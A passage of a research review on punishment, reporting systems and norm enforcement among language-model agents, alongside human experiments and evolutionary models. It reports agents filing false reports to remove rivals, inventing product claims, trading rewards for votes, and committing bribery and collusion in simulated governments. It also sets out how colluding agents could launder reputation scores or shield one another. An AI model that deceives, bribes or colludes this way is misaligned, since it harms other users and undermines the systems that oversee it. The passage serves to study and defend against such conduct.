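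Teo explains these results with level-k theory, which ranks players by how many steps they reason about others. A level-0 player chooses without strategy, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on. In this explanation, a model recalls one level for each type of game and keeps to it whatever happens in the rounds. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model what the others would contribute, it raised its contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each token of theirs, about as much as conditional cooperators do. But in actual play, the models' contributions stayed flat or rose, while people's fell.

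The prompts that Teo prints suggest a simpler reason why punishment failed, which is that agents did not know about it when they contributed. The printed prompts for contributing do not mention punishment, so an agent could at most have noticed that it had earned less than expected. People in the human experiments knew about the fines before they contributed, so the threat could deter them. Agents choosing whom to punish saw only the current round's contributions and were not told whether anyone had punished them earlier, so they could hardly have retaliated.

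Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found much the same with 12 models from several developers. Being able to punish significantly lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models he could compare, by as much as 53 per cent of the tokens available. Agents punished in almost every run, and across models the typical agent spent 2.5 points a round on it. Each point spent takes three from the target, so this destroys ten points per agent, when full cooperation gains each agent only 12. Contributions fell most in the models that spent most, but this does not prove that punishing caused the fall, since agents may have punished more because others were giving less. Two models never punished, and their contributions did not change.

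Punishment also had less decline to reverse than it does among people, whose contributions fall without it. In the game without punishment, seven of the 11 models with enough data contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same and one contributed less. Punishment cannot raise contributions much when agents already contribute nearly everything, but it can still discourage them from contributing.

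### A fishery with a voted rule

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, replaced the pot with a stock of fish. Each agent chose how hard to fish, could pay to punish another agent, and saw how some of the others were doing. The group then voted on a rule in plain words, such as how much to catch, and each agent judged for itself who was breaking it. The prompts gave no formula linking effort to income, so that agents could not recall the solution to a textbook game. A run ended after 50 rounds, or earlier if the fish were nearly gone or an agent starved, so agents could fail by fishing too little as well as too much.

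Where fish multiplied quickly, groups running on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 often lasted close to the round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups lasted about 30 rounds. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found the reverse for reasoning models. This may be because agents in a fishery benefit from working out how the resource responds to use, whereas agents who reason this way in a public goods game mostly learn that free-riding earns more.

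Gupta and colleagues then removed the information about others' success, the vote, or both. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, the shortest of any version. Groups that started with selfish norms and had only the vote lasted 38. Agents in every version could apparently still punish, so the ability to punish did little for groups without a shared rule to enforce. Gupta and colleagues turned punishment off only in a separate simulation, whose agents followed fixed numerical rules. The fish in that simulation ran out faster once punishment had stopped.

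### Rules that agents write themselves

Agents allowed to write their own rules could include punishment. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared two ways of producing rules for groups of six agents, all running on GPT-OSS-120B. The groups played a public goods game, a grid world in which agents gathered resources and could attack or steal, and a trading game.

In the first method, deliberation, agents started without rules. Every ten rounds, each agent could propose up to two amendments, and the group adopted those that won a majority, without debate. In the second, evolution, a language model repeatedly wrote and revised sets of rules, and a program kept those that scored best in trial games. Agents then received the winning set as fixed instructions. For the public goods game, evolution produced three rules: contribute all ten tokens; spend one token, and no more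 than one per round, on punishing a player who gave less in the previous round; and announce that you will contribute.

No group in the 30 deliberations proposed costly peer punishment, meaning a rule that tells an agent to give up something of its own to lower another agent's payoff. However, 29 adopted what Niranjani and colleagues call administrative penalties, which are losses that the simulation or its overseer is supposed to impose, such as a 5 per cent cut for contributing too little. These resemble pool punishment, except that no agent gives anything up to fund them. Nothing in these games enforced the penalties. One group decided that the system would automatically deduct any shortfall below a minimum contribution, but the simulation had no mechanism for this, and agents read the rule and chose whether to obey.

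Niranjani and colleagues believe that a self-governing group is reluctant to impose sanctions on its own members, while an outside optimiser is not. The evidence is weaker than 0 in 30 suggests. The trading game had no punishment action, and only ten of the runs were public goods games. In those, an overseer also removed the poorest player every ten rounds, so an agent that spent its own tokens on punishing came closer to removal. The prompt for the model that searched for rules also explained free-riding and listed punishing among the possible actions, while the prompt for amendments asked agents why players were being removed.

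It is also unclear whether punishment made the evolved rules work. In the public goods game, groups with evolved rules scored 0.472 on a measure combining wealth, survival and conflict, compared with 0.376 after deliberation and 0.336 without rules. The maximum was about 0.6. But the appendix defines conflict in this game as the share of tokens spent on punishment, and conflict was zero in every run, so the agents spent nothing on punishment. The agents with evolved rules seem to have contributed because their instructions told them to. The threat of punishment may have helped, but the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of the instructions.

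When the researchers lowered the multiplier from 1.5 to 0.75, so that ten contributed tokens became 7.5, the evolved rules still told agents to contribute everything. Following those rules now produced a score of 0.477, below the scores for deliberation (0.536) and no rules (0.513).

### How far the results reach

Results can depend heavily on the prompt. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points and another's by 40. However, only 8 of 71 changes that left the information intact had a significant effect, compared with about half of the changes to what agents were told. In Teo's game, calling the sanction "points" instead of "punishment" lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's contributions from 10.7 to 5.9, but no name had a consistent effect across model sizes.

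Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found steadier behaviour when they tested one cooperative model, Llama, and one uncooperative model, o1-mini, under changed conditions, with a single run of each. Neither model responded as deterrence would predict. Llama still contributed 18.8 tokens when a punishment token took away only one, so its contributions are unlikely to have depended on the threat. When a higher multiplier made contributing less of a sacrifice, o1-mini contributed 1.4 tokens instead of 5.4.

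Models may also be repeating the results of famous experiments from their training data. Bin Tareaf tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers to share 100 points and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Rejecting a low offer is a form of costly punishment, and people typically reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the game so that a player who rejected an offer got 40 points and would therefore gain by rejecting anything lower. Only one of the 12 models, a version of DeepSeek-R1, consistently rejected offers below 40. Qwen3-32B started rejecting offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which fits the human pattern rather than the new payoffs.

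Recall cannot be the whole explanation, however. A model replaying Gürerk's experiment would punish more than it rewarded, and one replaying Fehr and Gächter's would contribute more under the threat of fines. Recall better fits the first round, in which eight of Bin Tareaf's 11 models matched the human contribution of about half the tokens. None matched the human contribution in the last round.

The agents' public goods games are also short, mostly ten or 15 rounds. Gürerk's human participants had 30 rounds to change their minds about sanctions, and in the experiment by Gächter, Renner and Sefton, punishment raised earnings over 50 rounds but not over ten.

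The models in these studies are also old. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their games in early 2025. Bin Tareaf's study dates from August 2026, but it used open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, the largest with 32 billion parameters. None of these studies includes a frontier model from late 2026. Li and colleagues did test newer models, but only on learning a hidden rule from other agents' penalties. The older results do not show how better models would behave, because reasoning models cooperated less in the public goods game but lasted longer in the fishery and, as onlookers, punished more like people. Bin Tareaf's data cannot settle this, because his only reasoning model completed a single run of the public goods game.

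## False reports, bribery and collusion in sanctioning systems

In most of the games covered so far, punishing another agent reduced the punisher's own payoff, so it was hard to get anyone to do it. Many online platforms avoid this problem by letting users report others at no loss to themselves and suspending accounts on their behalf. If the accused is a competitor, the accuser gains from the suspension even if the complaint is false. When punishing reduces their payoff, agents are tempted to leave it to others, but they also have less reason to abuse it, and that restraint is missing when reporting involves no loss.

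False reports differ from honest errors because the accuser doesn't believe them or doesn't care whether they are true. Some antisocial punishment comes from resentment of cooperators, but an accuser may make a false report only to have fewer rivals.

### Agents that report their rivals

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested how language-model agents use a free reporting system. They built three simulated environments with written rules and let every agent report any other. In the first version, the platform removed an agent after a single report, and that agent earned nothing for the rest of the game.

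| Environment | What an agent does each round | What it earns | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, 16 to 64 agents | Posts an advertisement for its product | One point for each of 64 simulated users who prefers its post | Meta's advertising policies |
| Chatbots, 16 to 64 agents | Answers the same request as a randomly chosen opponent | One point if most of five simulated users prefer its answer | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
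| Fishery, 4 to 20 agents | Takes up to 100 fish from a shared lake | One point per fish | The UN's code of conduct for fisheries |

Games lasted up to 15 rounds, and half the agents were bad. Ye and Steinhardt created the bad agents by fine-tuning Qwen3-Next-80B on bad advice and insecure code. Earlier research had found that such training makes models misbehave on unrelated tasks too. The good agents had the same amount of extra training on good advice and secure code. Neither kind was trained in advertising, fishing or reporting, and both were instructed to follow the rules.

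The bad agents broke the rules far more often, for instance by inventing product features and user endorsements. In the advertising and chatbot games, they also filed a much larger share of false reports. As a result, the platform removed agents that had broken no rule nearly as fast as it removed violators. One advertiser reported a speaker seller because the seller's post "might be taking away potential customers from my product".

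The pattern held when Ye and Steinhardt fine-tuned a different model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the advertising game, false reports also increased when they doubled the bad training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples. Agents in the chatbot setting seldom thought about reporting, so the researchers added a reminder asking every agent, good or bad, to consider its place on the leaderboard and whether its last opponent deserved a report. This qualifies the chatbot result, because the prompt brought up rivalry and reporting together.

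In other runs, the bad agents were ordinary models with aggressive instructions. Some were told only to win at all costs, some were also given a hint that the enforcement system could remove rivals, and some were told outright to file reports with clever justifications. In the advertising and chatbot games, agents told only to win filed somewhat more false reports than good agents, and those with the hints came close to the fine-tuned agents.

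### Why the fishery differs

In the fishery, the fine-tuned bad agents filed mostly accurate reports, and the platform removed violators faster than compliant agents. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents' interests, since a fisher gains most when whoever takes the most fish is removed. An advertiser, by contrast, gains as much from removing an honest rival as a dishonest one if their posts are equally popular.

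The simulated lake holds up to 3,000 fish, and the stock grows fastest, by 225 fish a round, when the lake is half full. Twenty agents can share that growth indefinitely if each takes 11 fish. An agent that takes 100 uses about as much as nine restrained agents, so even a selfish fisher has reason to report the overfisher rather than a restrained agent.

It is less clear that the agents work this out. Sixteen advertisers sharing 64 votes average four each, and removing one raises the others' average by 0.27 votes a round. With 64 advertisers, the gain is only 0.016. Agents that weighed the gain would file fewer false reports in the larger game, but Ye and Steinhardt found no significant change. They suggest that agents may lie whenever it helps at all, or that current models are not sophisticated enough to adjust.

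The fishery also makes violators easy to spot, because every agent sees the others' catches. Even so, agents told to win at all costs made so many false accusations that most agents were gone within three rounds.

### Checking reports and penalizing liars

Ye and Steinhardt then tried a series of repairs. The simplest was to check each report before acting on it. A very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, reads the rules, the accuser's reason, and the target's actions over the last three rounds, including its messages. The platform removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation. But the platform has to check every report, and a liar whose report is rejected can file another.

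The second repair removes any agent whose report the verifier rejects. This stops repeated lying, but it also removes honest agents that make a single mistake.

The third repair gives each agent a reliability score based on its record:

reliability = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*),

where *v* is the number of its reports that the verifier accepted and *f* the number it rejected. The 2 and 3 give every newcomer the benefit of two imaginary accepted reports and one rejected one, so it starts at 2/3. The score works as follows:

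1. Each report adds the reporter's reliability to a running suspicion score for the target.
2. When the suspicion score reaches 2/3, the verifier checks the target, and the platform removes it if it has clearly broken a rule.
3. Everyone whose report contributed gets an accepted or a rejected report on its record, and the suspicion score returns to zero.

A newcomer can therefore trigger a check alone, but an agent with a poor record must report the same target repeatedly or have others report that target too. However, an agent can "launder" its reputation by mixing true reports with false ones. To prevent this, Ye and Steinhardt first multiplied each rejected report by a factor *k* = 3. They then made the penalty escalate, so that the first rejected report counts 3, the second 6, the third 9, and so on.

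Suppose an agent has 10 accepted and 20 rejected reports. With equal weights, its reliability is 12/33. With asymmetric weights, *f* becomes 60 and the reliability is 12/73. With escalation, *f* becomes 3 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 630, and the reliability is 12/643.

| | Equal weights | Asymmetric weights | Escalating penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability with 10 accepted and 20 rejected reports | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
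| Reports against one target that this agent needs to trigger a check alone | 2 | 5 | 36 |
| Accepted reports needed to make up for 2 rejected ones | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| Accepted reports needed to make up for 5 rejected ones | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| Most lies in 300 reports without falling below 2/3 | 100 | 42 | 9 |

With equal weights, an agent can lie in almost a third of its reports indefinitely and keep a newcomer's standing. With asymmetric weights, the limit is a seventh. With escalation, no proportion of lies is safe, because the penalty grows with the square of the number of lies while the credit for honest reports grows only linearly.

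Escalation is also hard on honest agents that make mistakes. After two rejected reports, an agent needs 18 accepted ones to recover, and the game lasts only 15 rounds. The agent stays in the game, but its reports have little influence, so the platform may lose a useful witness.

These scores only determine whose reports get checked. The verifier still decides whether the target has broken a rule, so a launderer gains nothing unless the verifier makes a mistake. A persuasive lie might cause a mistake, because the verifier also reads the reason the accuser gives. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that they did not consider attacks on the verifier.

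### Results in 12 settings

Ye and Steinhardt tested each system in the three environments against each of the four kinds of bad agent, using eight random starting points per setting. They tracked the proportions of violators and compliant agents that each system removed over time. In the table, 1 means a system did no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better.

| Environment and type of bad agent | Remove on report | Check reports | Remove false reporters too | Reliability, equal weights | Reliability, escalating |
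|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Advertising, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Advertising, hint of abuse | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Advertising, told to abuse | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
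| Chatbots, hint of abuse | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, hint of abuse | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to abuse | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

No system was best everywhere. Removing false reporters ranked first in five settings, all with bad agents whose instructions mentioned abuse of the system. Such agents lie so often that they are easy to identify from their reports. But in the chatbot game with fine-tuned agents, removing false reporters did worse than chance, because it also removed compliant agents for honest mistakes and for the verifier's errors. Escalating penalties ranked first or second in 11 settings and never did worse than 1.77, so they are the safer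 choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect.

Reliability scores can also reduce checking, since reports from known liars seldom reach the verifier. With escalating penalties, the verifier processed less text in 8 of the 12 settings than when it checked every report. Across the 12 settings, the difference ranged from 37 per cent less text to 71 per cent more. The increases may arise because agents that stay in the game keep filing reports.

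Small differences in the table mean little, because in a separate test with half as many runs, the escalating system scored 3.40 instead of 2.76 with fine-tuned advertisers. That test also compared values of *k* from 1 to 7. The standard value of 3 was best in six of nine settings, but results rose and fell irregularly as *k* increased.

The labels are also imperfect, because a language model classified which agents had broken the rules. Its labels matched a stronger model's for 81 to 89 per cent of agents, and most of its errors were missed violations. A bad agent also counts as compliant if the platform removed it before it broke a rule, so some removals that look wrongful may have been of agents that would have broken the rules later.

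On a real platform, a liar could open a new account and start again at a score of 2/3, which the simulation's fixed population ruled out. Agents could also adapt to their current score or work together, but the proofs about laundering cover only a single agent that lies in a constant proportion of its reports. The only penalty was permanent removal, and Ye and Steinhardt suggest trying temporary suspensions or reduced visibility when the evidence is doubtful.

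### Bribing the punisher

Offenders can also escape punishment by bribing whoever imposes it. Muthukrishna (2018), in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, describes an experiment that he and three colleagues published in 2017. In Canada, 274 people played a public goods game in groups of four to seven. In each round, the computer randomly picked a leader, who could spend tax money to punish the others. In the bribery version, players could also offer the leader some of their points, and the leader chose whether to take each player's points, punish the player or do nothing.

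Bribery reduced contributions by 25 per cent on average because leaders did better by punishing people who didn't bribe them than people who didn't contribute. A point in the pot returned 0.3 or 0.6 points to the leader, depending on the group, while a point given as a bribe was worth a full point. When each tax point removed three points from the target instead of one, the odds that a leader took a bribe roughly doubled. Stronger punishment supports cooperation when leaders are honest, but here it gave them more leverage to obtain bribes.

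When the pot paid poorly, publishing everything the leader did recovered nearly all the lost contributions if leaders were strong, but had no effect if they were weak. In the weak-leader case, publishing only the leader's own contribution lowered contributions further. Muthukrishna explains that transparency shows people what others do, so if most people contribute little and nobody can stop them, contributing looks foolish.

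*Corruption drives the emergence of civil society* (Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues, 2014) studies bribery in an evolutionary model. It adds "corruptors" to the optional public goods game of Sigmund and colleagues, in which members can pay into a fund that fines everyone who doesn't pay. A corruptor contributes nothing and pays the fund a bribe of 0.35 to avoid its fines. An honest member pays 1.7, of which 1 goes to the public good and 0.7 to the fund.

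When the fund's fines were severe, the members who paid into it made up the population only 35 per cent of the time, agents that opted out 20 per cent, corruptors 19 per cent and ordinary defectors 11 per cent. When the fines were weak, peer punishers made up the population 93 per cent of the time. A corruptor can bribe the fund but not its fellow players, who keep fining it directly. The fund also fines peer punishers, because they don't pay into it, so severe fines drive them out and remove the only punishment that bribes can't stop.

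Abdallah and colleagues then added agents that pay into the fund and also punish defectors themselves. These agents made up 96 per cent of the population even when fines were severe, although they bore both expenses. They are still vulnerable to drift, because agents that only pay into the fund do equally well while nobody defects, and corruptors can return once those agents are common.

The fund in this model takes every bribe and is not an agent with its own payoff, so the model does not show when officials would choose to be corrupt. *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012) models punishers who can choose to defect without being punished themselves. Such corruption can sustain cooperation, but small payments from cooperators to punishers destabilized corrupt societies. Honest punishers then spread, and the resulting societies were better off.

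Judges of reputation could take bribes too. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* models institutions that publish reputations, but leaves open what would stop an institution's members from selling good ones. In the donation game, a donor can keep a good reputation by helping at a cost of 1, so the donor would do better to pay any bribe below 1 instead. Selling reputations could therefore undermine cooperation even if each bribe was small.

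### Deals between language-model agents

The evidence on bribery comes from people and from simulated populations with fixed strategies. Language-model agents have made related deals, though not to escape fines. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played a public goods game under an elected manager who could punish or reward the others. Elections took place every five rounds, and candidates could send private messages to voters.

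When the manager had no salary, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Plus offered rewards for votes, at rates of 20 and 12 offers per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round). With a salary of five tokens a round, these rates rose to 23.8 and 26. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3 also began making offers, at rates between 1.4 and 7.2, but GPT-4o never did. Among the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could follow from offer to reward, both sides kept only 18 per cent. Voters broke 39 per cent of the deals and managers 33 per cent.

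A manager who pays for votes is using rewards meant to encourage contributions. But groups managed by Claude earned more than most, and Seyedin and colleagues concede that outsiders can hardly tell whether a given deal is corruption or leadership. They ran only five games per setting and report no margins of error.

Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, simulated governments of 21 to 28 language-model agents, each playing an institution such as a ministry or a court. Another language model searched the transcripts for 14 kinds of abuse, including bribery, procurement collusion and selective enforcement. With GPT-5 mini agents, it found bribery, fraud or similar corruption in 75 per cent of runs under a centrally planned government, 42 per cent under a federal one and 30 per cent under a mixed system with an elected parliament. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures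 were 10, 60 and 0 per cent. A charter forbidding bribes and collusion reduced abuses in some settings but did not reliably prevent severe ones.

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the form of government matters more than the model, except for models that turn corrupt under every system. However, the two models did worst under different governments, and each figure comes from only 8 to 12 runs. A single flagged passage marks a whole run as corrupt. If the 28,112 passages all came from the 180 runs reported, each run had about 156, and a judge that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean passages would mark 79 per cent of clean runs as corrupt. The results do not show how often officials took money to spare an offender.

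### Payments that trap a learner

Reinforcement learners can exploit each other through rewards as well as fines. The master's thesis *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) uses the payment method of Yang and colleagues in their lever-and-door game, where an agent loses 1 point by pulling the lever for the other. The thesis lowers the reward for leaving from 10 points to 1.1. Ordinary learners, without payments, then stay where they are and earn nothing, so any learner that ends up below zero with payments would have done better without them.

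One agent learned to pay the other to pull the lever, then stopped paying. The other kept pulling the lever and lost points in every episode. When Chelărescu let agents refuse payments, the exploitation ended, but so did the cooperation, and both agents stayed put and earned nothing. A payment benefits both agents only if it is between 1 and 1.1 points, which leaves little room for a fair bargain.

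In the river-cleaning game, the agent that collected apples gave its partner so much reward for cleaning that the collector ended with about −60, while the cleaner earned about 100. Ordinary learners earned about 5 each. When the collector tried to give less, the cleaner stopped working. These experiments involved two agents and rewards only, so they do not show whether learners would use threats of punishment in the same way.

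### Groups that accuse or shield together

Reliability scores assume that agents report independently. Under escalating penalties, a liar with one rejected report has a reliability of 1/3 and can't trigger a check alone, but two such liars can do it together. If each liar has two rejected reports, it takes four of them. Requiring several accusers helps against honest errors but is also vulnerable to collusion, because two liars who agree on a target always meet a requirement of two.

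A group can also raise its members' scores by having one of them openly break a rule while the others report the violation. Each reporter gains an accepted report, and the group loses only the rule-breaker's account. Where new accounts are free, members with bad reputations can easily restore them this way.

Colluding agents can protect each other more simply by never reporting one another. A system that relies on voluntary reports then depends on outsiders to notice their violations. Ye and Steinhardt suggest making each agent review another agent chosen at random every few rounds. This would make silence harder, though accomplices could still approve of each other when they were paired.

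There is little evidence that language-model agents make false reports, bribe or collude. In rare cases, Ye and Steinhardt saw bad agents in the advertising game threaten rivals or ask other agents to report a third. Some agents in the fishery proposed overfishing in secret or threatened to report competitors. The verifier can read such messages when it checks the agent that sent them, but it checks an agent only after others have reported it. Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents trained or instructed to work as a group.

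## When groups of agents enforce rules that people did not choose

The lying accusers in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments misused rules that people had written. Agents that can punish each other could also enforce rules that no person wrote or wants. In July 2026, OpenAI agents organised themselves under rules of their own. Some such rules would be harmless, like the taboo on a harmless berry. A group that learns its norms from past sanctions may settle on a poor one by accident. But punishment can even support a rule that plainly harms the group, because the penalty deters agents whatever the reason for it.

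### Why punishment can keep almost any rule in force

The general argument comes from *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992). In its model, "moralists" follow a rule, punish anyone who breaks it, and punish anyone who fails to punish, as under Axelrod's metanorm.

Suppose the four players in the running example have a rule that everyone must throw away ten of their 20 tokens each round, which benefits nobody. Each member responds to an offence by buying two points against the offender, which takes six tokens. A member who keeps the ten tokens loses 18 to the other three. If one member breaks the rule by mistake and another lets it pass, the lenient member saves two tokens and loses 12 to the remaining two. The rule halves everybody's income, but nobody gains by dropping it alone. In a group of *n* members who each take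 *f* from every offender, such a rule is stable if

(*n* − 1) × *f* > the cost of obeying, and (*n* − 2) × *f* > the cost of punishing one offender.

What the rule does for the group appears in neither condition. Larger groups meet both more easily, because more members fine each offender.

The argument holds only if members can see who failed to punish and agree on what counts as an offence. Somebody must also break the rule now and then, or the willingness to punish can gradually disappear, as it did in Axelrod's simulation. Enough members must already be enforcing the rule, too. In a group whose members keep their tokens, a lone moralist would throw away ten, spend six on fines and take six from each of the others, who would still do better by keeping their ten. Which rule a group ends up with therefore depends heavily on its history.

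Without fines for those who don't punish, the result is much weaker. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that even if punishing brings the punisher a net private benefit, punishment may spread at first but cannot exceed a modest frequency. Whether people punish non-punishers is disputed. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* calls the assumption that they do questionable, and the conclusion that punishment can stabilise anything premature. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, mention a case that fits the assumption closely. Under some student honour codes, those who fail to report a cheat are guilty too, and so are those who fail to report the people who tolerated the cheat. The dispute matters less for software agents, since a designer can build in the motive to punish non-punishers, as Axelrod did.

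If punishment can stabilise so many rules, it can't by itself explain why groups often have useful ones. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* attributes useful rules to competition between groups, which can happen through war but also through people copying successful groups or moving to them. *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, a norm's evolution depends on how large a burden it places on the individual, so harmful norms are as likely to evolve as beneficial ones.

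Groups of software agents face a kind of competition if their operators shut down groups that do badly. But this removes only rules that lower whatever the operators measure. A rule that improves a group's measured performance but harms outsiders or the operators themselves would survive and might spread.

### A harmful norm in the laboratory

Peer punishment can push people to make themselves poorer. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017), Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues changed the public goods game so that contributing no longer helped the group. In one version, each contributed token returned one token, divided among the four members. In the other, it returned 0.8 tokens, so every contribution made the group poorer.

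| Total return on each token | Average contribution without fines | Average contribution with fines |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Players who contributed more than the rest of their group handed out most of the punishment, and those who contributed less received most of it. In the version with the lower return, players who could fine each other ended the experiment 10.8 tokens poorer. This equals the loss from contributing 2.7 extra tokens in each of 20 rounds, with each token losing a fifth of its value. The figure therefore leaves out the fines and what players spent on them, so the real loss was larger.

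Retaliation can't explain much of this, because players did not know who had punished them and got new labels every round. To test whether a norm was involved, Abbink and colleagues showed the instructions to new participants and paid them for guessing how appropriate others would most often rate each contribution. In every version, more than half rated contributing nothing as inappropriate, although it was the best choice for the group. Some participants also saw 19 rounds from a real group that could punish. The more punishment they saw, the more strongly they condemned contributing nothing (rank correlation −0.67, with 30 participants).

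The participants may have brought this norm from everyday life, where contributing usually helps. If so, punishment preserved a rule in a setting where it no longer made sense, which could easily happen to agents too. A rule that they learned to enforce in one environment may do harm in another, and they wouldn't find out because the fines would keep everyone from trying the alternative.

### Enforcing a rule that most members reject

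The people in Abbink's experiment seem to have thought the norm was right. Centola and colleagues asked whether a group can enforce a rule that almost all its members privately oppose. They start from the idea that people who follow a rule only to avoid trouble may worry that others will notice, and that criticising a rule-breaker is an easy way to look sincere.

Their simulation has 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. A few "true believers" always follow the rule, and they press others to follow it if more than one of their eight neighbours is breaking it. The rest are disbelievers, whose opposition ranges from 0 to 0.38. A disbeliever complies if the share of its neighbours pressing for the rule, minus the share pressing against it, is greater than its own opposition. It also presses others to comply if that difference exceeds its opposition by more than 0.125, the model's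 enforcement cost. The table applies these rules.

| Neighbours pressing for the rule, minus those pressing against it | Disbelievers who comply | Disbelievers who also enforce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 66% | 33% |
| 3 | 99% | 66% |
| 4 | 100% | 99% |

Five true believers scattered at random failed to spread the rule, since each disbeliever near them felt pressure from only one neighbour. When the five were placed together, nearly the whole population came to follow and enforce the rule. Disbelievers next to three of them complied and began to press their own neighbours, who then complied too. Once everybody near the believers complied, the believers stopped enforcing, and the disbelievers kept the rule in force without them. Adding an equal number of equally stubborn opponents did not prevent this.

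Adding believers could even make the rule spread less, because believers surrounded by other believers saw no need to enforce it and left pockets of disbelievers alone. Centola and colleagues also let agents who had long enforced the rule start to believe in it. The rule then collapsed, because the converts no longer had to prove their sincerity and were not convinced enough to enforce it for its own sake.

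The rule spread only when agents saw just their neighbours. When every agent saw all the others, five believers were a negligible share of the population, and it took about a third to start a cascade. Replacing more than a tenth of the grid's links with random ones also stopped the spread. Random links give agents a more accurate picture of how few others support the rule, and they reduce the overlap between neighbourhoods that lets pressure pass from one to the next.

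If artificial agents behaved this way, removing the agents that started a bad rule would not end it. Showing all agents what the whole population does would be a better defence. But the model assumes that agents fear seeming insincere, and it does not show that a program would acquire this fear.

There is some evidence from people in Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*. In this study, 51 students each tasted three wines, two of them identical and one spoiled with vinegar. Before giving their own ratings, they saw those of four other tasters, simulated by computer, who rated one of the identical wines far below the other and below the spoiled one. A fifth simulated taster then rated the identical wines the same. Afterwards, the students graded each other's ability as tasters, either anonymously or in front of the group.

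Twenty-seven students followed the majority in rating one of two identical wines below the other. They graded the dissenter lower than the rest when grading publicly, but higher when grading anonymously. Some of the 27 may really have preferred one wine, since 11 students rated the wines in the opposite order. But a sincere preference would not explain why the grades depended on whether they were public.

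In a second experiment, students rated a deliberately meaningless academic text. On a scale where an A is 4, they gave it 1.56 in private and 2.73 after seeing four others praise it. As in the first experiment, those who praised it marked a dissenter down when others could see their grades, but in private they graded the dissenter about the same as the other raters. A third study found that people take enforcement as a sign of genuine belief, which gives them a reason to fake it.

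But in a pilot with 18 people, participants refused to go along when the majority preferred spoiled wine to a good one. People may need some doubt about their own judgment before they enforce somebody else's, at least when the pressure is mild. Graders also lost nothing by giving a bad grade, so these experiments do not show that people would enforce a rule they reject if they had to give something up to do it.

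### Agents correcting agents on Moltbook

Field evidence on artificial agents comes mainly from Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026. It works much like Reddit, except that AI agents post, comment and vote, and people can only read. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that users install on a computer and that can act without supervision.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, searched 39,026 posts for wording that urges action, such as "run", "must" or "how to", and found it in 18.4 per cent. They sorted the 5,712 comments by keyword and counted warnings such as "unsafe" or "don't do this" as norm enforcement. Warnings made up a larger share of comments on posts that urged action than on other posts, and approval made up a slightly smaller share. Insults were rare on both kinds of post.

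Manik and Wang take this as a sign that agents challenge risky instructions, but their word list detects instructions, not risk. A post telling agents they must never run unknown code would count as urging action, and a reply agreeing that this is risky would count as a reprimand. There were so few comments that at least 85 per cent of the posts had no reply. Manik and Wang also acknowledge that they could not tell whether any agent carried out the instructions.

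In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for norms in the 189 communities with at least 100 posts. A program grouped similar posts, and a language model judged whether typical examples from each group followed a clear convention. They found at least one convention in 130 communities. These conventions are norms only in the sense of regular behaviour, since the test did not measure whether agents punished departures from them.

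A flood of posts about a token-trading scheme provided a better test. These posts made up 57 per cent of everything in the data, and 96 per cent of the posts on 9 February. Feng and colleagues examined 160 communities that had nothing to do with such schemes:

| | Communities the scheme entered | Communities it did not enter |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 47 | 113 |
| Discussed the scheme | 30 | 60 |
| Contained at least one complaint | 21 | 30 |

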